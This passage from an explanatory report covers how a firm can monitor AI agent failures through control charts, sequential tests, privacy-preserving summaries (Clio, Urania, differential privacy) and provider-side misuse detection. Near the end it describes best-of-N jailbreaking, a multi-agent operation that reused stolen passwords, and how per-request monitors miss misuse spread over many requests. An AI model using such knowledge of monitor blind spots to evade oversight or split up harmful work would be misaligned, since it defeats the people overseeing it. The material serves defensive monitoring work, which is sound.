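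The same formula applies to the clerks' reports if the firm treats the clerks as a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.999. Sixty reports from 20,000 tasks then give the correct failure rate of 2%. But if the firm wrongly assumed that clerks report 5% of failures, it would estimate a failure rate of about 4%, and if it assumed 20%, it would estimate 1%. In theory, the firm could measure the reporting rate by checking how many of the failures found in an audit the clerks had also reported. With 6 failures and a reporting rate of 10%, though, most audits would contain at most one reported failure.

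### Noticing that something has changed

The firm may not need the exact failure rate to notice that the agent has got worse. A control chart compares each week's number of reports with the variation expected by chance. If reports arrive independently, the variance of the weekly count equals its average, so an average of 60 reports a week has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. The formula from SigmaZone, a maker of statistics software, sets the upper limit at the average plus a chosen number of standard deviations. With the usual three, the limit is about 83 reports.

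Three-sigma limits produce about 27 false alarms in 10,000 checks if the data follow a normal distribution, according to course notes from Auburn University, or roughly one every seven years on a weekly chart. The chart would quickly catch a doubling of failures if clerks kept reporting as before. About 99 reports would arrive each week, and the count would exceed the upper limit of 83 more than nine times in ten. A 50% rise would bring about 79 reports and exceed the limit in only about one week in three. The lower limit, about 37, is also useful because a sudden drop may mean that the form has stopped working.

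The limit of 83 holds only while the number of tasks stays the same. If the firm grew to 30,000 tasks a week, it would expect 90 reports from an unchanged agent. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* recommends charting the rate instead of the count when the volume changes. At 3 reports per 1,000 tasks, the limit for 30,000 tasks is about 3.9 per 1,000, or 118 reports.

The other condition, independence, often fails. Pan and colleagues counted how often test drivers or software switched off autonomous mode in self-driving cars on Californian roads between 2017 and 2019. For two of the four companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but after allowing for this extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. If the variance of the invoice firm's reports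 is twice their average, the upper limit should be about 93.

The firm can also chart its audit results. Macmillan's statistics textbook recommends different types of chart for proportions, such as the share of failures in a sample, and for counts of events. With 300 audited runs and a normal failure rate of 2%, the upper limit is about 4.4%, so 14 failures would raise an alarm. If the failure rate doubled, the chart would raise an alarm in only about one week in three. The audit chart is slower than the report chart, but it doesn't depend on the clerks' willingness to report.

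Small, lasting changes can stay below a three-sigma limit for a long time. A cumulative-sum chart detects them by adding up each week's excess over the average. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the sums stay near zero for seven samples and climb from the eighth, when the average shifted. The firm converts each week's count into standard deviations above or below 60 and subtracts an allowance, k. It adds the result to the running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, h. SigmaXL, another software vendor, uses a default k of 0.5 and h of 5.

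Suppose reports rise to 72 a week, as they would if failures increased by about 30%. Each week is then 1.55 standard deviations above the average and adds 1.05 to the total, which passes 5 in the fifth week, even though no single week comes near 83. A larger allowance gives fewer false alarms but reacts more slowly. With k at 0.9, the same rise would take eight weeks to detect. The manual from the software company SAS describes three main ways to design such a chart. One is to choose k and h to give the desired average time before an alarm, both when nothing has changed and when a shift of a given size has occurred.

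### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If the firm ran a separate test each week and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Sequential tests keep the total risk below a chosen level no matter how often the firm checks the data.

One kind of test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the failure rate exceeds 2%. It starts with an imaginary €1, which it multiplies by 1.98 after each audited run that fails and by 0.98 after each one that succeeds. At a failure rate of exactly 2%, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching €20 at that rate is at most 1 in 20. The firm can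 therefore check the balance after every audited run and raise an alarm once it reaches €20. If the true failure rate is 4%, this will take roughly 400 audited runs on average.

The guarantee holds only if the firm decides the size of each bet before seeing the result, and earlier runs don't change the chance that the next one fails. A batch of related failures could break the second condition. Auditing the runs in random order reduces that risk.

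### Finding groups that suffer more failures

Overall averages can hide a group of users or tasks that fares much worse. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses reports to find such groups, by comparing each group's share of reports with its share of all users. If credit notes make up 10% of the invoice agent's tasks but 25% of its error reports, they are reported 2.5 times as often as expected.

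The test checks whether this ratio exceeds a threshold, β. But a high ratio may only mean that the group reports more readily, so the firm also has to assume a limit on that difference. Dai and colleagues define the reporting rate as the number of reports divided by the number of actual harms. If the group's ratio exceeds β and its reporting rate is at most b times the overall rate, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. In their example, a group exceeds the threshold at β = 1.75 and over-reports by at most 25%, so its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

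If the firm knows more about how often clerks report failures and successes, it can estimate the group's actual failure rate. If clerks report 10% of failures and 0.1% of successes for every kind of document, a ratio of 2.5 means that the agent fails on about 6.5% of credit notes, more than three times the average of 2%. The ratio of reports understates the difference because clerks mistakenly report some successes for every kind of document.

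The researchers propose running the test as reports arrive, using a betting method like the one above, in which each report counts for or against the claim that the group is over-represented. They run one test per group and divide the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. Suppose the firm watches 20 groups with a total risk of 5% and sets β at 1.5. The alarm for credit notes would go off after about 180 reports of all kinds, or three weeks, and somewhat later in practice because the bet size has to be tuned as reports come in.

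Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US database that takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. With the reports in their original order, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and they had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

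They then tested the method on mortgage applications from 2019, where they could compare its findings with the true outcomes. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy ratio of debt to income. The data covered about 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders, in 115 groups. No real complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them under three patterns of reporting and averaged over 100 random orderings. The betting test gave these results:

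| Who reports | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the group found | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

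The test found groups that did suffer more, even when most reports came from people who hadn't experienced the harm. One of the two other tests Dai and colleagues tried was less reliable. It relies on an approximation that holds only for large numbers of reports, and under the third pattern with β at 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. A higher threshold makes the test very slow. At 60 reports a week, the invoice firm would wait about two months for 519 reports and more than three years for 9,977. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the result.

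The groups don't have to be demographic. The researchers suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and the invoice firm could compare agent versions, document types or accounting systems. The firm would need to know each group's share of all tasks, which it can get from metadata. The method detects larger groups sooner than small ones with the same excess risk, so a problem at a single client may take a long time to detect.

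### Duplicate, coordinated and false reports

A clerk, her manager and the unpaid supplier may all report the same wrong payment, so the firm should count runs rather than reports when it estimates the failure rate. This is easy if every report includes a run number. If one faulty update sends 40 payments astray in separate runs, the firm should count 40 failures in the failure rate but only one event on a chart that assumes events are independent. If every underlying problem produced three reports, the variance of the report count would be three times its average, and the chart's upper limit would rise from 83 to about 100.

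Coordinated reports can be honest. Suppose a manager at one average client asks her clerks to report every error. About 8 of the client's 400 weekly tasks fail, so its reports rise from about 1 to about 8 a week. The client now accounts for 2% of all tasks but more than 12% of reports. A test for over-represented groups could wrongly single it out as having the worst service, when its clerks are only the most diligent at reporting. The test assumes that no group over-reports by more than 25%, which is false here. Before acting on an alarm like this, the firm should ask whether the client has changed how it reports.

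Some people may deliberately submit false reports. Dai and colleagues' position paper on individual reporting lists attempts to game the system as a serious concern and cites review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews. A client that wants a refund also has a motive to invent failures. If a firm normally receives 60 reports a week, 24 invented ones are enough to push the count over the upper limit on its chart. False reports can also hide a problem. If they raise the weekly average to 100 while the firm is setting up its chart, the upper limit becomes 130. After they stop, failures could double, bringing reports to 120 a week, without setting off an alarm.

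Requiring a valid run number and accepting one report per run makes flooding harder, especially since the numbers are random, but a client can still report its own successful runs as failures. The firm can therefore check a random sample of reports, one of the design options Dai and colleagues include. If it examines 30 of 60 reports and confirms 20, about 40 of the 60 are probably genuine, with a 95% interval of roughly 32 to 47. At closed clients, the person with access to the traces would have to do the checking, which is little protection if the client itself is filing the false reports. The bank's record of who received the money would be better evidence.

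The firm shouldn't discard a burst of similar reports just because it looks organised. The complaints about ChatGPT in April 2025 were also similar and arrived together, and some users had deliberately provoked the bad answers they posted, but the fault was real. A random audit helps to distinguish a real rise in failures from a change in reporting, because the people who send reports can't influence which runs the firm selects. If reports double while the firm keeps finding about 6 failures in 300 audited runs, a change in reporting becomes more likely, although ruling out a moderate rise in failures would take several weeks of audits.

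## Summarising conversations and agent records that staff may not read

An alarm on one of the invoice firm's charts suggests that failures have risen, but it doesn't show what the agent is doing wrong. At open clients, a reviewer can read the failed runs and sort them by cause. At closed clients, software might sort them and pass on only descriptions of the groups, such as "agent chose between suppliers with similar names: 45 runs last month". The firm could then repair the supplier search without seeing any invoices.

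The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design and reports Anthropic's own tests of it.

### How Clio forms its groups

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A program computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a language model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. The model has instructions to leave out private information.

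Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic chooses k to suit the size of the dataset, and k can be many thousands.

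Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. A model then checks these descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to narrow ones.

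If the invoice firm built something similar, the Harlow run might lose its details like this:

| Stage | What remains of the Harlow run |
|---|---|
| Trace | Invoice 4471 from Harlow Print, €4,180, booked to supplier 2071 |
| Extracted answer | "The agent paid the first of two suppliers with similar names" |
| Group | One of 45 runs with similar answers |
| Description | "Payments booked after an ambiguous supplier search" |

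Clio's groups come from the data, so unlike the fixed labels in the firm's access table, they can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated. Someone still has to choose the question. If the firm asked only what kind of document the agent had processed, the Harlow run would be grouped with thousands of ordinary printing invoices.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the method would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens, at 2024 prices. At that rate, summarising the closed clients' 8,000 weekly tasks would cost about $4, or more if the agent's traces were longer than a typical chat.

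### What the accuracy tests measured

To test the whole process, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio sorted them into small groups and matched each group to a topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations on 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to poorer test data, because Claude gave evasive responses when asked to write such conversations.

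Anthropic's staff also checked real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most of the errors were in long conversations where the model left out some of the user's requests. In a review of 5,904 group assignments, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their group.

Such errors, like a monitor's false alarms, matter most when failures are rare. If software put 3% of the closed clients' weekly runs in the wrong group, that would be 240 runs, more than the 160 that failed. The firm would therefore have to correct the size of a group such as "wrong supplier" before using it as a count.

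The tests also measured whether Clio recognised what a conversation was about, which is easier than judging whether the AI did its job. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because nobody validated accuracy on those questions. The invoice firm would mostly ask about behaviour. If a model accepted the agent's confident closing message in the Harlow run, it would group the run with successful payments, and no later stage would correct the mistake.

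Tamkin and colleagues list other limits that better models wouldn't remove. Clio can't determine what a user intends, so harm may go unnoticed if the user disguises it, as with a forged invoice, or spreads it over several requests. Clio also analyses only the conversation, not its consequences, so it wouldn't reveal that Harlow Print never received its money. And because it reports only patterns across many conversations, it can't show that a particular kind of failure never happens.

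### From chats to agent runs

In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use sessions to look for harms that its tests had missed. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but they don't say how many problems Clio found or how many it missed.

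When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. In one case Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were acting together, and Anthropic removed them after a manual investigation. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations or customer-specific data, but this describes its use for studying general patterns. A company that buys a similar service should ask whether the supplier has a second mode with different rules, and who may use it. Anthropic excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, from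 both kinds of analysis.

A larger study of agent runs followed in 2026, after Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. One group, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. It asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared sessions from before and after the release of a new model. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. The invoice firm could similarly check its own model's judgements on open clients' runs.

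The outside researchers never saw Claude's conversations, which made badly worded questions hard to detect. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault. The invoice firm would face the same risk if it tested its questions on open clients and then used them on closed ones.

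A question that assumes a fault is especially misleading. If the firm asked "What did the agent do wrong?" about every run, the model would find something to criticise in each one, and the groups would make it look as if the agent always fails. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, or to have a separate classifier pick out the relevant conversations first. A group's title can also sound worse than its typical member. Anthropic admits that the instructions for writing descriptions favour clear statements of harm, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy".

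The sizes of the groups are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and small differences in wording can split one fault across several groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its Claude.ai website cover several topics. An agent run that used the wrong supplier and the wrong currency would be counted under only one of those faults. Anthropic recommends counting fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the free-form groups to understand what each category contains.

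Anthropic already stores the conversations it analyses and only has to keep staff from reading them, but the invoice firm can't receive its closed clients' traces. A client that ran the software alone would have too few failures to form groups. Clients could still send the firm totals for fixed categories, but to discover new categories they would have to pool their records somewhere the firm can't read them.

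### Do the descriptions give people away?

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include anything that would identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. Many of the invoice firm's suppliers would be that small. They had a model rate text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody) and counted ratings of 1 or 2 as private. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the extracted summaries. None of the final group descriptions received a rating of 3 or below.

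The rating model correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, but it was another language model judging text written by language models. It also rated each description separately, whereas an outsider could combine several with public information.

For the 2026 release, Anthropic therefore gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the published groups, $1,000 of Claude credit, and two weeks to identify someone. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. This kind of leak is more likely with agents, whose tools insert the same text into every run. If only one of the invoice firm's clients used a particular accounting system, a phrase from that system's error messages would identify the client.

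Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that such protections are strong enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, they attacked a local copy of Clio and could reliably extract the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target chats when the system ran on Qwen models, and from 17% when it ran on Claude models. They don't accept that the Imperial College audit rules out their attack. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Kairouz works at Google and is an author of a rival method described below.

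Statistics can reveal what the descriptions leave out. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the third category because it is too small, but a reader can subtract the other two from 100% and learn that one conversation showed high frustration. If the invoice firm published failures by category and by client, someone could do the same.

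### Planted names in CanaryBench

A monitoring team can test for leaks by planting strings that should never appear in the output. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and put such strings, called canaries, into about 60% of them. The canaries included invented email addresses, telephone numbers, postal addresses and unusual phrases. Software then used k-means to group the conversations by the words they contained, and described each group by quoting examples from it.

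Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 had at least one in their published description. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked, because a description quotes just a few conversations. Nearly every description of such a dataset would therefore expose someone, although most people in it would be safe.

Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and used pattern-matching software to remove identifying strings. None of the remaining descriptions contained a canary, but these defences also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32, a loss of 41% of the findings.

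This result is weaker than it looks. Mehta tested the two defences only in combination, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The removal patterns included strings that looked like the canaries, so a perfect score is unsurprising. Even without that advantage, zero leaks in 32 descriptions would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 9%. The test also counted only exact copies, so a description such as "the printer in Ghent that sued its landlord" would not count as a leak.

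CanaryBench's set-up also differs from systems like Clio, in which a model reads summaries and has instructions not to repeat private details. Identifiers are less common in real conversations, appearing in about 10% of Anthropic's sample compared with at least 60% of CanaryBench's. The 96% leak rate is therefore a reason not to quote users, but it can't be applied to every system of this kind. CanaryBench also used single messages, while an agent's trace may repeat a supplier's name in the invoice, the search and the booking, so the software has several chances to miss it.

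The invoice firm could also use its test with invented invoices on the descriptions of groups, searching them for reworded details as well as exact copies. It should base its minimum group size on the number of clients. Mehta's minimum is 25 conversations, which an average client, with 400 tasks a week, could reach alone.

### What differential privacy guarantees

All these protections depend on how well language models and patterns recognise private details. Differential privacy instead limits how much a published result can depend on any one record, whatever the record contains. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition:

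Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is a program that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a published result. The datasets x and x′ are identical except that one has an extra record, and E is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair, including when x and x′ are swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make a result. δ (delta) allows for a small probability of exceeding that limit, and is zero in the simplest methods.

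Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain Harlow Print invoice is in the firm's data. With δ at zero, the published result could raise the competitor's confidence to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, or 73% if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the limit is 99.3%, too high to guarantee much protection. These are worst cases, and a typical result would reveal less.

The guarantee covers whatever the system treats as one record. If a record is one agent run, a clerk who handles 100 runs has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. The values of ε also add up when a system publishes several results about the same people, so a weekly report that protects each clerk at ε = 1 could reach a total of 52 after a year. If the system protects only single runs, the weekly values don't add up, because each run appears in just one report.

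### Why rare failures disappear

To publish a count with differential privacy, a program usually adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero. The standard deviation of the noise is about

1.4 × c / ε

where c is the most that one person can add to the count. Suppose a fault affects 8 clerks, and each clerk counts once. With ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the published number will usually be between 5 and 11. With ε at 0.1, the standard deviation is 14. The published number could easily be anywhere from −22 to 38, so the firm couldn't distinguish the fault from no fault.

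If the program counts runs and each clerk can contribute up to 20, the noise has to hide all 20. Its standard deviation grows twentyfold, to 28 at ε = 1 and about 280 at ε = 0.1. A fault that affected 8 runs would be undetectable at either value of ε.

Protecting a whole client is harder still. An average client contributes 400 runs, so the noise on a count of failures would have a standard deviation of about 570 at ε = 1, while the closed clients together have only 160 failures a week. If the program counted at most 10 failures from each client, the standard deviation would fall to 14. Most clients have about 8 failures, so the total would still be roughly right. But if an update caused 60 failures at one client, the program would count only 10, and the cap would conceal the client that most needed help. Counting how many clients had at least one failure of a given kind needs the least noise,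 but doesn't show how many failures each client had.

Noise affects large counts much less. Suppose wrong-supplier payments rose from 40 in one week to 60 in another, and the program protected single runs at ε = 1. The noise on the difference would have a standard deviation of 2, compared with about 10 from ordinary chance. At ε = 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 20, as large as the rise.

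### Adding noise before the data leaves the client

This calculation assumes central differential privacy, in which a trusted program sees the exact data and adds noise once, at the end. If the clients don't trust anyone with the exact data, they can use local differential privacy, in which each user's computer adds noise before it sends anything.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clerk had to correct a booking, the computer randomly sends either the true answer or its opposite. At ε = 1, the probability is 73% for the true answer and 27% for the opposite. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the firm knows these probabilities and can use them to correct the total. The formula is the same as for an automated monitor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.73.

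The estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. If none of the 8,000 bookings needed correcting, the firm would expect about 2,150 "yes" answers, all false. If 2% needed correcting, it would expect about 2,225 "yes" answers in total. The difference of 75 is hard to detect because chance alone moves the total by about 40. The estimated failure rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so a true rate of 2% would give a 95% interval from zero to roughly 4%. To reduce the standard error to 0.2 points, the firm would need about 235,000 answers, or more than half a year of the closed clients' tasks. Adding noise centrally at the same ε would add an error of only about 0.02 points.

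The invoice firm has a better option, because its clerks already trust their own employer with the bookings. Each of 20 closed clients can count its own failures and add noise to the total before sending it. At ε = 1 for each run, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 6 runs, so the firm would see roughly 148 to 172 failures when the true number is 160, without receiving an exact count from any client.

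### Urania's summaries and their cost

Counts are fairly easy to protect in this way, but free text isn't. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give Clio a formal guarantee because its descriptions are so rich. Urania, developed by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, solves the problem by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the descriptions.

Like Clio, Urania has a model summarise each conversation and converts the summary into an embedding. It then groups the embeddings with a differentially private version of k-means, which adds noise to the centres of the groups, and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It also adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small.

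For the remaining groups, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A second model writes each group's description from these keywords alone. Because the keywords are already protected, nothing the second model does with them can weaken the guarantee.

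Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio, since Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code. They ran both on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The totals below add up ε for all of Urania's steps, including an ε of 1 for the group sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list.

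| Setting, as named in the study | Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting gives only a weak formal guarantee. Its total ε is 5, at which the competitor in the earlier example could become 99.3% confident. That setting still lost most of the topics: Urania produced only about 300 groups, compared with about 3,700 at the loosest private setting. The researchers attribute much of the loss to the clustering step, which places many centres far from any conversation as the noise increases. They suspect that it systematically excludes some kinds of conversation but couldn't tell which. Small topics, such as an unusual failure, may be among them.

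Urania's results look better on other measures, but these are less relevant to monitoring. Its descriptions stayed close in meaning to the simplified Clio's at every setting, but this measure compares each description Urania produced with its nearest counterpart, so it doesn't count topics that Urania missed. A language model also chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it rated both systems poorly when it scored the descriptions separately, with averages below 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

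Descriptions written from keywords can also mislead. The keywords "supplier, duplicate, payment" fit both an agent that pays invoices twice and one that catches duplicates before paying. Random noise can even let an empty group pass the size check, and Urania then gives it random keywords and describes a topic that nobody discussed. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) tests a newer method against a baseline modelled on Urania. The baseline's instructions tell the model not to invent examples or claim to have read the records. Such instructions make the descriptions less misleading but can't restore the context that the keywords leave out.

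Urania's guarantee also protects only single conversations. Liu, Cohen and colleagues leave protecting users who contribute many conversations to future work. This gap is important for an agent that one clerk uses hundreds of times a month.

### Google's deployed system

Google has since deployed a simpler design in Recorder, the voice-recording app on its Pixel phones, according to Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduced the design as a way to learn how people use AI features on their devices and where those features fail.

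*Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a system with three parts: sealed hardware called an enclave, a language model that interprets the data inside it, and differential privacy for the totals that come out. The talk slides published by USENIX show a model assigning labels such as "business meeting" to transcripts of recordings. The system limits how much each user can add to a count, adds noise, and withholds rare labels. An analyst can ask any question but receives only the resulting counts. Neither the analyst nor the system's operator can see the transcripts.

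The slides give ε = 1 per user for discovering labels, which is stricter than any setting in the Urania study and protects each person rather than each conversation. Google can use a setting this strict partly because it publishes counts of short labels rather than descriptions of groups, and because a widely used app has enough users to make the noise negligible. If 5,000 people used a feature, an error of one or two wouldn't matter, but it would matter more in the invoice firm's example, which has only 20 closed clients.

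The invoice firm could adopt the basic design with labels such as "similar supplier names" and "amount misread". The labels would be only as accurate as the model that assigned them. Differential privacy protects labels whether or not they are correct, and it adds noise on top of any labelling errors.

### Which questions a group summary can answer

A more detailed description is more useful for a repair but could refer to fewer people. "Payments with supplier errors" is safe but too vague to help an engineer much. "Payments to the first of several suppliers with similar names" points to the search function and still fits many clients. If the description added the accounting system, the country and the week, it might fit only one. The firm should therefore choose which details to include based on the question it wants to answer.

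| The firm's question | What a group summary can contribute |
|---|---|
| What kinds of failure are common at closed clients? | A good list of leads to investigate |
| Did wrong-supplier payments rise after an update? | An answer, if the firm counts the same fixed category before and after |
| What share of tasks fails? | A rough estimate, once the firm has corrected for labelling errors |
| Is one client much worse off than the rest? | Usually nothing, because a group from one client is too small to publish |
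| Is an employee submitting forged invoices? | Little, unless authorised staff can trace results to accounts |
| Did the agent send €400,000 to the wrong account yesterday? | Nothing |

A longer reporting period can reveal faults in the middle of this table. If similar supplier names cause 12 wrong payments a week, a minimum group size of 25 would keep them out of a weekly report but not a monthly one. But the firm would learn about the fault later, after more suppliers had gone unpaid.

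A differentially private report can't reliably reveal a single grave case, and neither waiting nor a better language model would change that. The privacy guarantee is meant to make the presence or absence of any one run almost impossible to notice. Suppose the report raises an alarm 1% of the time when nothing has happened. At ε = 1, with δ at zero, adding one disastrous run can increase that probability to at most 2.7%.

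For such cases, the firm needs to run a supplier-name check on every payment, inside the client's own system. The check could hold any large payment whose supplier name doesn't match and alert the person at the client who is allowed to read the trace.

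## Safety monitoring by model providers when the customer keeps the data

The invoice firm can run a name check inside a client's system because a single payment can show that the supplier is wrong. A model provider often can't recognise serious misuse, such as preparation for a cyberattack, from a single request. It needs to compare requests over days or weeks, but under zero data retention it has no earlier requests to compare. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced systems in which the customer keeps the content and the provider's software searches it.

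### What a monitor misses when it judges each request alone

Suppose one account in 100,000 is misusing a model, and a monitor sees a request that is twice as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest user. The probability of misuse rises to about 2 in 100,000, which no sensible monitor would treat as an alarm. If the same account sends twelve such requests and they are independent of each other, the ratios multiply to 2¹², or 4,096 to 1. Then

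odds of misuse = (1 / 99,999) × 4,096 ≈ 0.041

which is a probability of about 4%. A monitor that judged the requests separately would have dismissed the account twelve times. But 4% is also far too low to justify closing the account, because about 24 honest accounts would show the same pattern for every misuser. Someone has to review the case. With evidence of this strength, it would take 17 requests to push the probability above 50% and 21 to reach 95%.

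Real requests are rarely independent. A consultant hired by a bank to test its defences might send twelve suspicious requests for one innocent reason. If those twelve contain only as much information as four independent requests, the ratio is 16 to 1 and the probability of misuse is about 0.016%. A monitor that multiplied the ratios for all twelve would overstate the odds of misuse by a factor of 256.

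In this example, the provider could discard the text and keep one running score for each account. That works only if software can judge each request as it arrives. A question about a particular type of router may look suspicious only after a later request names the company that uses it, and by then the provider has discarded the question. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. The dispute is about what information the system retains and who holds it.

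The providers give several examples of misuse that develops over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

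Stolen access is another example, and it could affect the invoice firm directly. If a thief copied the key that the firm's agent uses to call the model, the thief's requests would look to the provider like those of a paying customer in good standing. The best clue would be sudden questions about software vulnerabilities from an account that had only ever processed invoices. To detect that change, the monitor needs information about the account's normal activity.

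### The dispute over 30-day retention

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required customers using its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, to let it retain prompts and outputs for 30 days. The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept other customers' data. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. If software flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless software had flagged it or the law required longer storage.

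*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, by the Bloomberg journalist Metz, quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing such data would breach the GDPR and privacy rules. That claim overstates the GDPR, which sets no fixed retention period, but a customer's own contracts and secrecy rules may well forbid storing the data.

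Customers also had practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business which lets another supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many customers accepted that a person should look at flagged activity but wanted their own employees to do it, because strict rules govern who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports.

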